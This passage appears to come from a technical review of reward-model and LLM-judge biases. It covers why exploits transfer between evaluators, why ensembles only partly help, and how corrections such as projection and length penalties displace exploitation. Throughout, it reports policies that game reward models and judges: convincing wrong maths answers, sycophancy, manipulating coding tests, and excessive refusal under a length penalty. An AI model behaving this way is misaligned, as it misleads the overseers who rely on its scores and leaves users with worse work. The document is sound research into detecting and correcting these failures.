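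A shared surface bias would still add to the correlation. In the invented example of two evaluators that favour padding, that bias alone produced a φ of about 0.1. Position bias can have a similar effect. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards answer A on RewardBench, despite being told to ignore the order.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking common errors to named features. Its method splits what the scores of 11 to 20 small open judges have in common into one factor for quality and others for shared distortions, without using any correct answers. The researchers then checked which text features correlated with each distortion. On a set of peer reviews, one distortion had a correlation of 0.49 with length and another had −0.46. On a set of safety comparisons, the correlation with length was 0.12.

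Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate that length accounts for about a quarter of the variation in each of the two peer-review factors and 1% to 2% in the safety factor. These are shares of the variation in an estimated factor, not of the correlation between judges' errors, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that length is the cause.

By default, the method treats the strongest pattern the judges share as quality. If every judge strongly favoured long answers, some of that bias could end up in the quality factor. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no method can avoid this problem using scores alone. An error that raises every evaluator's score by the same amount looks identical to a real improvement in quality, so detecting it requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

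A more direct test would adapt Kohli's shuffling. Researchers could group response pairs by the difference in length between the right and wrong answers, shuffle each judge's errors within the groups, and measure how much correlation remains. Length differences could account for that remaining correlation. The same could be done for lists or bold text. Longer answers may also be harder to judge, so the result would be an upper limit on the effect of shared bias.

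Surface bias and noisy labels also overlap as explanations. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on human preferences after researchers randomly swapped some of the labels. As the swapped share rose from zero to half, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Two teams with equally careless annotators could therefore both end up with reward models that overrate long answers, even if the annotators had no such preference.

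### The evidence for reward models

No study of reward models matches Kohli's, which used many evaluators and a hundred human labels per item. The closest is Afrin and Shihab's experiment on four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Because reward models give continuous scores, Afrin and Shihab compared the sizes of the models' errors instead of counting wrong choices. The four models were equivalent to 1.56 independent votes on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on responses from another, which implies average error correlations of about 0.52 and 0.56.

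That is higher than for Kohli's judges, but the measure of quality was another reward model, built on Llama. As with noisy human labels, its mistakes make the other four look more alike than they are. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference adds the same amount, its variance τ², to every variance and covariance in the calculation. Suppose the four reward models made completely independent errors with variance σ². Their apparent correlation would then be

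τ² / (σ² + τ²)

If the reference were as noisy as the reward models it was checking, the measured correlation between the errors of independent models would be 0.5, and four of them would seem to be worth 1.6 votes. Published correlations are only slightly lower.

The reference could easily be that noisy. When Afrin and Shihab compared two possible references from different model families, the two references' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the correlation is real. Measuring φ on items whose answers a program can check would avoid this problem, and the scores Fein and colleagues collected from five reward models on maths and multiple-choice questions would be enough for a first estimate.

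## Whether shared biases explain why exploits transfer

When two evaluators often err on the same items, an output that fools one is more likely than usual to fool the other. An average error correlation doesn't show which outputs will fool both, or whether a surface feature is responsible. A simple model helps separate these questions.

### A model with shared and private errors

Suppose evaluator m scores each response at its true quality plus an error:

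e_m = 0.6s + 0.8u_m

All evaluators share the term s, while u_m applies only to evaluator m. The terms are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each evaluator's error therefore has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, close to the average that Kohli found among nine judges.

If we sample several responses of equal quality and keep the one evaluator A scores highest, the choice depends only on A's errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and A overrates the chosen response by t, B will overrate it by 0.36t on average. In best-of-16 sampling, A's error on the chosen response is the highest of 16, which averages about 1.77, so B overrates that response by about 0.64 on average.

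Reinforcement learning against A gives the same ratio. With a KL penalty of λ, it raises the average of s by 0.6/λ and the average of u_A by 0.8/λ. A's average score therefore rises by 0.36/λ + 0.64/λ = 1/λ, and B's rises by 0.36/λ.

Individual exploits can transfer much more or much less than this average. A writing habit that raises s by 2 adds 1.2 to both A's and B's scores, so it transfers completely. A habit that raises u_A by 1.5 also adds 1.2 to A's score but nothing to B's. Someone who sees only A's scores can't tell these two exploits apart.

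The term s covers every error that evaluators share. It would include a bias towards length or lists, but also plausible mistakes that most language models miss. Transfer is therefore evidence of a shared error, but that error may not involve a surface feature.

### What would establish the explanation

To show that a shared bias explains why exploits transfer, researchers would need to do four things:

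1. Find outputs that evaluator A overrates, and confirm their low quality with people or a program.
2. Score the same outputs with evaluator B, which played no part in the search, and compare them with ordinary outputs of equal quality.
3. Measure B's bias towards the suspected feature on separate counterfactual pairs, and check that it predicts how much each exploit gains on B.
4. Neutralise the feature, by removing it from the exploits or making B insensitive to it, and see whether the gain disappears.

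Suppose an exploit found on evaluator A pads each answer with 200 words and raises evaluator B's score by 0.9 standard deviations. On separate counterfactual pairs, B's score rises by 0.3 standard deviations for every 100 words, so length should account for 0.6 of the 0.9. If trimming the padding lowers B's gain to about 0.3, length explains two-thirds of the transfer. If the gain stays near 0.9, the exploit works on B in some other way, even though both evaluators favour long answers.

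The prediction is easiest to test where evaluators have opposite biases. Padding a correct maths solution made the older DeBERTa reward model more likely to choose it and four newer models less likely to. If shared length bias explains transfer, an exploit that pads answers to raise their DeBERTa scores should lower their scores on the newer models. A model-specific quirk, such as the Skywork model's bias toward triple spaces, shouldn't transfer unless the other evaluator has it too.

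B also needs to be independent of the policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. If developers had updated B on the policy's outputs, B's agreement with A would be less informative.

No study discussed here has completed all four steps. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found exploits on one evaluator and scored them with others. Fein et al. and Bharadwaj et al. measured the biases of several evaluators but didn't use those measurements to predict which exploits would transfer. Lai et al. came closest. They tested one judge's biases on five others and checked the effect of length, but they checked length only for the judge on which they had run the search.

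Other researchers have neutralised a bias without testing exploits found on other models. Sun and colleagues, for example, switched off the Markdown features in several reward models. This sometimes damaged the models' judgement of other answers, so a lower score for an exploit wouldn't prove that the exploit had relied on Markdown. Removing the Markdown from the exploit would be a cleaner test.

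A correction may also fail to remove B's bias. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reweighted preference data. Retraining on the reweighted data raised accuracy on items with an elaborate wrong answer by up to 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B but by at most 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. If an exploit still worked on the retrained Llama model, the model's remaining bias towards elaborate answers could be the reason.

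Researchers should also neutralise the feature in the exploits they already have, without training a new policy. Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising one feature can push a policy towards a correlated feature, so a new policy's success on B might come from a different exploit.

### Scoring one judge's exploits with another

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models to solve school maths problems, using an LLM judge's verdict on each solution as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. During training, the judges accepted more answers while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. In one case, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge's acceptance rate for the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while that model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

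The wrong answers that succeeded were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One has correct working until the last line, where 5, 8 and 28 are added to get 31.

Wang then took wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and showed them to a judge from another family, Llama 3.2 3B. The measure of success was the fooled fraction:

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

Here f is the share of these wrong answers that the judge accepts, and f₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepted before the policy was trained against any judge. A value of 0 means the exploits work no better than ordinary wrong answers, and 1 means the judge accepts them all.

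Exploits found on the smallest Qwen judge hardly transferred. The fooled fraction for the Llama judge was 0.05 with the smaller policy's answers and −0.18 with the larger policy's. The Llama judge had accepted about 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers from the start, so a fooled fraction of 0.05 implies that it accepted about 48% of the exploits. That 48% would look like substantial transfer to anyone who didn't know the starting rate.

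Exploits found on the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges transferred somewhat better, with fooled fractions from 0.07 to 0.36. Some of these values are too high because the program that checked the answers misread some correct ones as wrong. A stronger judge may also catch the less convincing mistakes, leaving only answers more likely to fool any judge. But the types of mistake were similar across judges. In samples of 40 answers that fooled each judge, 10 contained arithmetic slips for the smallest judge, 12 for the middle one and 9 for the largest.

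The Llama judge is about as easy to fool as the Qwen judge of the same size, so a difference in robustness doesn't explain the weak transfer. When Wang trained the smaller policy directly against the Llama judge, the fooled fraction reached 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the Qwen judge. But the answers that fool them are largely different, so most of the exploitation seems to come from errors private to each judge.

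One difference between the runs was that policies trained against the Llama judge stopped marking the final answer with the hash signs used in the training solutions and began writing "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's output. Wang doesn't test whether this raised the judge's scores. Rescoring the solutions with only their endings changed would show whether the policies had found a bias specific to Llama.

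At least some of these exploits probably don't depend on length. In runs against a small Qwen3 judge, which weren't part of the transfer test, answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and those that didn't averaged 183.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a similar rise in convincing mistakes. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy against a judge raised the judge's pass rate on the same school maths benchmark from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the policy's accuracy stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy by 3 points and barely changed the pass rate, so the convincing mistakes came from training against the judge. According to Wang's summary, the study found that these errors transfer across judge families.

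The two studies' results may differ because their judges had different amounts of reasoning to check. Wang describes the policies in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* as having their reasoning suppressed, whereas Wang's own policies wrote out their solutions. Without much reasoning to check, judges may rely more on whether an answer looks plausible, and the same answers may look plausible to different judges. Neither study identifies a surface feature that explains the transfer.

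### How the search affects the result

The weak transfer reported in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* may partly reflect how its authors searched. Their method looks for responses on which reward models disagree. In the model above, the difference between two evaluators' errors is

e_A − e_B = 0.8(u_A − u_B)

Subtracting one evaluator's score from another's cancels the bias they share. Among responses of equal quality, a search for the largest difference therefore finds only errors the two don't share, and a third evaluator won't overrate the results on average. Such a search is useful for finding weaknesses specific to one evaluator, but it would understate how often exploits transfer in general.

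Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They argue that if the reward models share biases from their training data, the models will agree on an exploit and the method will miss it. This follows from how the method works, but they don't test whether it happens in practice.

Two policies with the same starting point may find the same exploit on different evaluators partly because both already tend to write that way. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that a judge's measured error rates alone identified the first flaw a policy exploited in 6 of 12 runs, while multiplying each rate by how often the policy already produced the flaw identified it in all 12. Scoring one policy's outputs with the other evaluator would show whether the exploit transfers, but not why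 the policy found it.

According to Wang, earlier work by Yixin Liu and colleagues found that policies can also learn adversarial outputs that succeed with a judge they didn't train against.

### Why averaging reward models only partly helps

Many developers combine several reward models into an ensemble so that their errors cancel out, but averaging cancels only the private errors and leaves the shared error in place. The table shows the average true quality and error in the response chosen by best-of-16 sampling, assuming that true quality varies between responses with a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the errors.

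| Scores used | Real quality | Shared error | Private error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Average of five evaluators | 1.45 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Averaging removes about three-quarters of the private error and leads to better responses. It also slightly increases the shared error, because less noise affects which response is chosen. The ratio of quality to shared error is the same in both rows, and adding more evaluators doesn't change it.

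In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of ensemble: reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and reward models from separate pretraining runs. Both did better than a single reward model, and varying the pretraining helped more. This result fits the model if reward models with the same pretraining have a larger shared error.

Neither kind of ensemble stopped policies from exploiting errors its members shared, such as the preference for lists. Changing the pretraining seed can't remove a bias that comes from the preference labels.

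In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles with each of five single reward models. They used up to 12,500 samples in best-of-N and at least 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They measured the quality of the results with a separate "gold" reward model and found that the ensembles reduced overoptimization.

This success is weak evidence about biases in preference labels, because the gold model also labels the training pairs. If the gold model favours long answers, the smaller reward models learn that preference, but the experiment counts it as quality. It counts only failures to imitate the gold model as errors, and these are more likely to differ from one reward model to another.

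In newer work, Beigi and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its sycophancy rate was 67.6%. Replacing the reward model with an ensemble cut the rate to 49.8%, and their own method cut it to 36.4%.

The method first trains a policy to find exploits and a classifier, called the auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's internal activations. It then multiplies each reward by a number that falls as an exploit becomes more likely according to the auditor. Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't use these activations.

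A version of the experiment on Llama 2 7B includes the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning, which makes it possible to see how much of each increase remained under the ensemble:

| Measure | Before PPO | PPO, one reward model | PPO, ensemble | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 52.8% | 46% |
| Response length, tokens | 148 | 347 | 224 | 38% |
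| Gaming of coding tests | 4.2% | 61.3% | 44.3% | 70% |
| Helpfulness, in the sycophancy experiment | 41.3 | 76.8 | 64.6 | 66% |

The last column may reflect weaker training rather than the part of each exploit that the reward models share, because the ensemble also lost a third of the improvement in helpfulness. Averaging scores reduces the spread of rewards, which has the same effect as increasing the KL penalty. A stronger KL penalty with one reward model gave a similar trade-off, with a sycophancy rate of 58.3% and a helpfulness score of 68.2.

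To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the ensemble and the single reward model at the same helpfulness or the same distance from the starting policy. They would also need each reward model's score for the exploits. If sycophancy persisted because all the models rewarded it, each model should score sycophantic answers higher than equally good answers without flattery. Beigi and colleagues don't report these scores.

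Gaming the coding tests was the most persistent exploit under the ensemble, although it isn't stylistic. The policy could manipulate visible tests instead of solving the problem. Several evaluators may miss this, even if they share no surface bias, because they all receive the same misleading test results.

Beigi and colleagues also report that exploitation spreads from one task to another. Training a policy only to exploit coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training another policy to exploit a chat reward raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Both results concern transfer between kinds of exploit within one policy, so they don't show whether an exploit found on one reward model works on another.

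Some of their results do affect how researchers should test that question, because sycophantic and overlong responses occupied nearly the same region in the reward model's internal activations. An auditor trained on sycophantic responses also detected length exploits with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for coding exploits. If an exploit combines flattery with length, removing only the extra words may therefore leave much of its gain on a second evaluator.

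### Using one reward model to check another

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared ten reward models, using one model's scores to measure the quality of policies trained on another. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. This supports measuring the trained policies, since accuracy alone doesn't reveal which errors a policy will exploit.

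*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trains policies against several reward models and treats a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. It repeats training three times for each combination of reward model and starting policy. In one set of experiments, the Skywork V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B provides the true reward, and ArmoRM replaces it as one of the models used for training. In another set, GPT-4 compares responses from before and after training.

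These designs already score a policy's outputs with a second evaluator, but they assume the second evaluator is correct, which hides the exploits that transfer best. In the model, a habit that raises s by 2 adds 1.2 to the scores of both the training model and the model used as the standard, so the experiment would record it as a real improvement. A private exploit adds 1.2 to the first score and nothing to the second, so the experiment would correctly identify it as an exploit.

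Changing the standard helps only if the new evaluator lacks the shared error. For example, GPT-4 would be a poor check on a preference for bold text because it has the same preference. Having people rate a sample of the outputs, or checking the answers with a program, would show how much of the increase in the second evaluator's scores was real. The same outputs could then serve as exploits to test whether a shared bias predicts transfer.

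### When reward models spread a feature they dislike

A feature can also become more common under several reward models even if none of them favours it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either an accurate, safe response that repeatedly used the word "AI" or a poor, often harmful response that didn't use it.

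Hahm and colleagues first tested whether four outside reward models favoured the keyword "AI". GPT-4.1 mini wrote pairs of responses with similar content, one of which mentioned AI frequently. All four reward models usually preferred the other response. Hahm and colleagues then used each reward model for best-of-N sampling from the policy. With every reward model, the chosen responses mentioned AI more often as N rose from 1 to 16.

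The scores explain this. The third column below shows the average effect of the keyword in the matched pairs. The last column shows how much higher the policy's keyword responses scored than its other responses.

| Reward model | Preferred the keyword version | Keyword effect, matched pairs | Keyword responses minus others, policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 |
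| SARM, Llama 4B | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM, Llama 8B | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM, Gemma 27B | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

Each reward model lowers its score for the keyword but raises it much more for the better content. The policy wrote a keyword response to about 42% of prompts containing "can you", so 16 samples would almost always include at least one. An evaluator that recognises the better answer will therefore also select the keyword.

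Human raters agreed that the keyword responses were better, so this isn't an exploit in the sense of an output that scores well above its real quality. In 36.1% of the raters' comparisons, the best response mentioned AI and the worst didn't, while the reverse was true in 1.3%. The shared-and-private model assumes responses of equal quality, but here the quality differs greatly.

This case shows why the frequency of a feature is unreliable evidence that shared biases explain transfer. "AI" became more common under four reward models, even though their measured biases predict the opposite. Comparing responses of similar quality shows that the increase did not come from a shared bias toward the term. The increase in lists under Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models may not reflect a shared bias either, unless the answers with lists were no better than the others.

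Hahm and colleagues tested the role of quality by training two more policies. When the keyword responses were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the keyword didn't become more common. These tests used reward models trained on each policy's own responses, so they don't exactly repeat the experiment with the outside models.

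Best-of-N with SARM, an outside model, made the keyword more common in the original policy's responses. But with two ordinary policies, in which the keyword had no special link to quality, raising N from 4 to 16 lowered its share from 15.6% to 13.4% in one and from 17.6% to 14.8% in the other. SARM was the evaluator throughout, so the difference must come from the policies.

The link between keyword and quality can still create a real bias if developers train a new reward model on the policy's responses. Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model this way, and it preferred the keyword version in 76.9% of matched pairs because it had learned to reward the keyword as well as the content.

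Combining reward models made this learned bias more consistent. Hahm and colleagues also tested WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models trained on the same data with different settings. The WARM model scored the keyword version higher in 96.8% of matched pairs. The keyword's average effect was 0.64 points, close to the single reward model's 0.61, but the scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.97 compared with 1.68. We would expect this if averaging removes private errors and leaves a shared one, although two reward models are too few to rule out other differences in their training.

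## What happens when a shared bias is corrected

Developers can correct a known bias by retraining the reward model, adjusting its scores afterwards or editing its internal activations. Each method has reduced the bias it targeted in at least one test. But correcting a bias towards lists may make the reward model penalise useful ones, and a policy that can no longer raise its score by writing longer answers may exploit another flaw in the reward model.

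### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues made new preference pairs in which the worse response also has the unwanted feature. For each feature, they:

1. took pairs from the Skywork data and checked both responses for the feature;
2. selected pairs in which neither response had it, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it;
3. labelled the original chosen response as better than the rewritten one;
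4. mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, to keep the training data close to normal responses, and fine-tuned the reward models on the result.

For example, jargon might be added to a rejected answer that blames clouds for the delay between lightning and thunder. The reward model would then learn to score the jargon-filled version below the correct answer.

Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores barely changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

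The way the pairs are built explains these mixed results. The response with the added feature is always the rejected one, so training lowers the model's preference for that feature, however strong or weak it was before. This helps with jargon, which the models chose far more often than people did. But the models chose lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so lowering those preferences moved the models away from human judgement. Developers could avoid this by first measuring how often people choose each feature, then correcting only the features that the model favours more than people do.

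GPT-4o rewrote only the losing response in each new pair, so the reward models could also have learned to penalise GPT-4o's style. The test mostly controls for this by using double rewriting, in which GPT-4o rewrites both versions. It can't show whether the correction also works on jargon written by a person.

*RewardExplainer* applies the same method to the biases it finds automatically, but discards a pair unless the chosen response is still better in substance after the rewrite. Without this filter, a rewrite that adds useful detail could make the rejected response the better one, and the label would be wrong.

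Developers can easily reuse counterfactual pairs, so an overcorrection could become a shared bias. This may already have happened with length, since Fein and colleagues attribute the newer reward models' bias against padding to overcorrection.

### Subtracting a length trend

Huang and colleagues published a correction in 2025 that needs only scores and response lengths. Lamparth and colleagues describe how it works. Researchers score a large set of responses, fit a smooth curve t that gives the typical score at each length, and subtract it:

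corrected score = r(x, y) − γ · t(length of y)

The constant γ sets the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 subtracts the whole trend. The method estimates the typical score at, say, 200 words by fitting a line to the third of the responses closest to that length, weighting the nearest ones most. This takes little compute and requires no access to the model's weights. But if longer responses really are better on average, the correction also removes part of the score that reflects their quality.

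The curve also combines responses to different prompts. In the earlier invented example, the question about the First World War had longer answers and higher scores than the one about the capital of France, so a straight line fitted to all six responses rises by about 0.024 points per word. Within each question, however, an answer that is ten words longer scores 1 point lower. Subtracting the line reduces the pooled correlation between length and score to zero, but it increases that penalty to 1.24 points.

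The results were similar on AlpacaEval, where Lamparth and colleagues found that the five reward models' average pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, while the within-prompt average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Among answers to the same prompt, all three Skywork models switched from favouring longer ones to favouring shorter ones.

On GSM8K, the correction instead raised the average within-prompt correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.096, and all five reward models ended up favouring longer solutions to the same problem. Harder problems probably lead to longer attempts and lower scores, so scores fall with length when all problems are pooled, and subtracting that trend favours longer solutions. Fitting the curve to differences between responses to the same prompt should avoid this.

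### Projecting a direction out of the activations

The correction proposed by Fein and colleagues works inside the reward model. To find a direction for length, they ran padded and concise versions of correct maths solutions through the model and recorded its final-layer activations, h, at the end of each response. They averaged the activations for each group, took the difference and scaled it to length 1, which gives the direction p. For any new response, they then replace h with

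h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and setting α = 1 completely removes the component along it. The model then computes its score from h′.

Suppose a reward model's score is its quality reading plus half its padding reading. A plain answer with a quality reading of 3 and a padding reading of 0.5 scores 3.25, while a padded answer with readings of 2.8 and 2 scores 3.8. Projection sets both padding readings to zero, so the plain answer now scores 3 and the padded one 2.8.

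Researchers don't need to know whether a model rewards or penalises the feature, so the method suits reward models with opposite biases. Before projection, padding a correct maths solution changed the five models' accuracy by between −25.0 and +34.2 points. After projection, the range was −6.4 to +0.8. The newer models' accuracy on concise solutions stayed about the same. DeBERTa still couldn't recognise correct solutions, so without its bias towards length it did no better than chance on padded ones either.

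Projection also reduced the effect of hedging. Before projection, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The models' preference for direct wording also came to depend more on whether they had identified the correct answer. On PlausibleQA, the Skywork Llama model had preferred the direct wording of the correct answer in 98.8% of cases when it ranked the options correctly and 87.2% when it ranked them wrongly. After projection, these figures were 74.3% and 23.1%.

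The right removal strength varies between models, though. Removing the directions for confidence labels at full strength raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 for the larger Skywork Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for the Skywork Llama model.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and didn't change with the hedging correction. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and projection can also change the size of the gap between scores. For one Skywork model, the hedging correction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. In reinforcement learning, smaller gaps act like a stronger KL penalty, so if a policy exploits the corrected model less, the reason may just be that it learned less from it. Lamparth and colleagues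 therefore recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after any correction.

### Why agreement is harder to remove

Projection worked much less well on agreement. Fein and colleagues found a direction that separates accepting a user's suggestion from rejecting it, then removed it from five reward models on four question collections. Acceptance of wrong suggestions fell in 17 of the 20 combinations, but in all 17 the model also became less likely to accept a right suggestion on questions it had first answered incorrectly.

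Projection often lowered the rate of accepting helpful corrections more than the rate of accepting wrong suggestions. On average across the four collections, the Allen Institute's model accepted wrong suggestions 51.9% of the time before projection and 50.1% afterwards, while its rate of accepting helpful corrections fell from 81.8% to 28.0%.

The direction represents agreement in general, so removing it affects agreement with both right and wrong claims. To remove only the harmful agreement with wrong claims, researchers would need a direction that separates the two. A linear classifier trained on the final-layer activations scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on this task, where 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 for separating padded solutions from concise ones.

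Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the middle layers of a chat model represent the two kinds of agreement along nearly unrelated directions. Reward models may therefore contain a usable distinction between them in an earlier layer, even if the final layer has mostly lost it. Projecting out a direction from a middle layer would test this.

### Effects on the responses selected

The best-of-64 experiment compared projection with trend subtraction on a policy's own responses. The win rates below compare the responses each corrected reward model selected with those the original selected. They come from AlpacaEval, which adjusts statistically for length.

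| Reward model | Within-prompt length correlation, original | After trend subtraction | After projection | Win rate, trend subtraction | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
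| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Projection moved every correlation towards zero and improved the win rate for four of the five models. But the comparison with trend subtraction gives projection an advantage, because Fein and colleagues fitted projection's direction to the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt, while they fitted trend subtraction to pooled responses. Trend subtraction may have done worse because of this difference in fitting, not because it corrects scores instead of activations.

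Projection removed most of the length correlation in the Allen Institute's model but gave the worst win rate in the table, so the correlation alone is not enough to judge a correction.

On GSM8K, which has an answer key, projection raised the average accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%, while trend subtraction lowered it to 61.2%. Almost all of projection's gain came from DeBERTa. The four newer models had little length bias on natural solutions, and removing it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

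### Choosing which bias to correct

Trend subtraction and projection each correct a bias that someone has named in advance. In September 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, proposed a way to choose among several corrections for each new dataset. It changes only the weights w of the final linear layer, which turns activations into a score:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

C is the direction along which the activations vary with a feature such as length or confidence, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If C is a unit vector, the correction gives the same scores as projecting C out of the activations with α = λ. The two methods differ in how they find C and decide when to use it.

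First, it trains an encoder to represent each named feature as a separate number, using both deliberate rewrites and natural differences between responses. A separate part of the encoder absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, so that the rewriter's style doesn't count as length or confidence. It then picks the edit strength that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, and applies the top edit or combines several.

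Across five reward models, the combined edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard items, 18.0 points on a set of human votes where style conflicts with the preferred answer, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. On the human votes, the Mistral-based model improved from 20.3% to 56.1%, while the smallest Qwen-based model rose from 22.9% to 39.7% and so still chose the wrong response more often than not.

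The method selects features without data on which responses people prefer, so it can detect that scores depend on length but not whether they should. Tests in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style can't reveal an overcorrection either, because a model that penalized that style would do well on them. *SteerRM* and *Patterning in Practice* both raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard items but lowered it on Easy ones, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style.

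Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward model for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the resulting responses as less verbose and less sycophantic, with similar overall quality. These ratings are better evidence than benchmark accuracy because they cover what policies write after the correction. But the policies could have changed in ways the ratings don't cover, such as writing more confidently.

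### When a length penalty changes something else

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a change by training Llama 3.2 3B against the Skywork V2 reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. For each setting, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps each.

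| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

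The penalty shortened responses as intended. But at the higher setting, the policies answered fewer TriviaQA factual questions correctly and stated more confidence in their answers. Accuracy and stated confidence barely changed in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both problems. Response length and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not reveal them.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which the policy switches from exploiting one bias to exploiting another. The reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, and hedges add length, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them. The numbers are weaker evidence for this interpretation than for the damage itself. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, but 0.15 of that came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The researchers also didn't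 measure whether the reward model was rewarding the policy's confidence, or whether the penalty led the policy to refuse more questions.

The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It also used four seeds per setting, which is few given how much the results varied. At the higher penalty, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

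Other evidence suggests that the replacement exploit depends on the models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025), who did not develop BiasReducer, tested a similar penalty with three other policies and another reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining exploit was excessive refusal. This evidence is qualitative, and Miao and colleagues didn't compare the amount of refusal with an unpenalised policy's.

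A length penalty could also make policies agree with users more often, because agreeing may take fewer words. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After accounting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In the GRPO runs, however, the penalty didn't significantly change how often policies abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it.

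### Why a fixed test set can't detect displacement

Reward-model benchmarks mostly contain responses written before the correction. They can show that the corrected model no longer favours length in those responses, but not what a policy will write once length no longer raises its reward. That depends on which features occur together in the policy's own writing.

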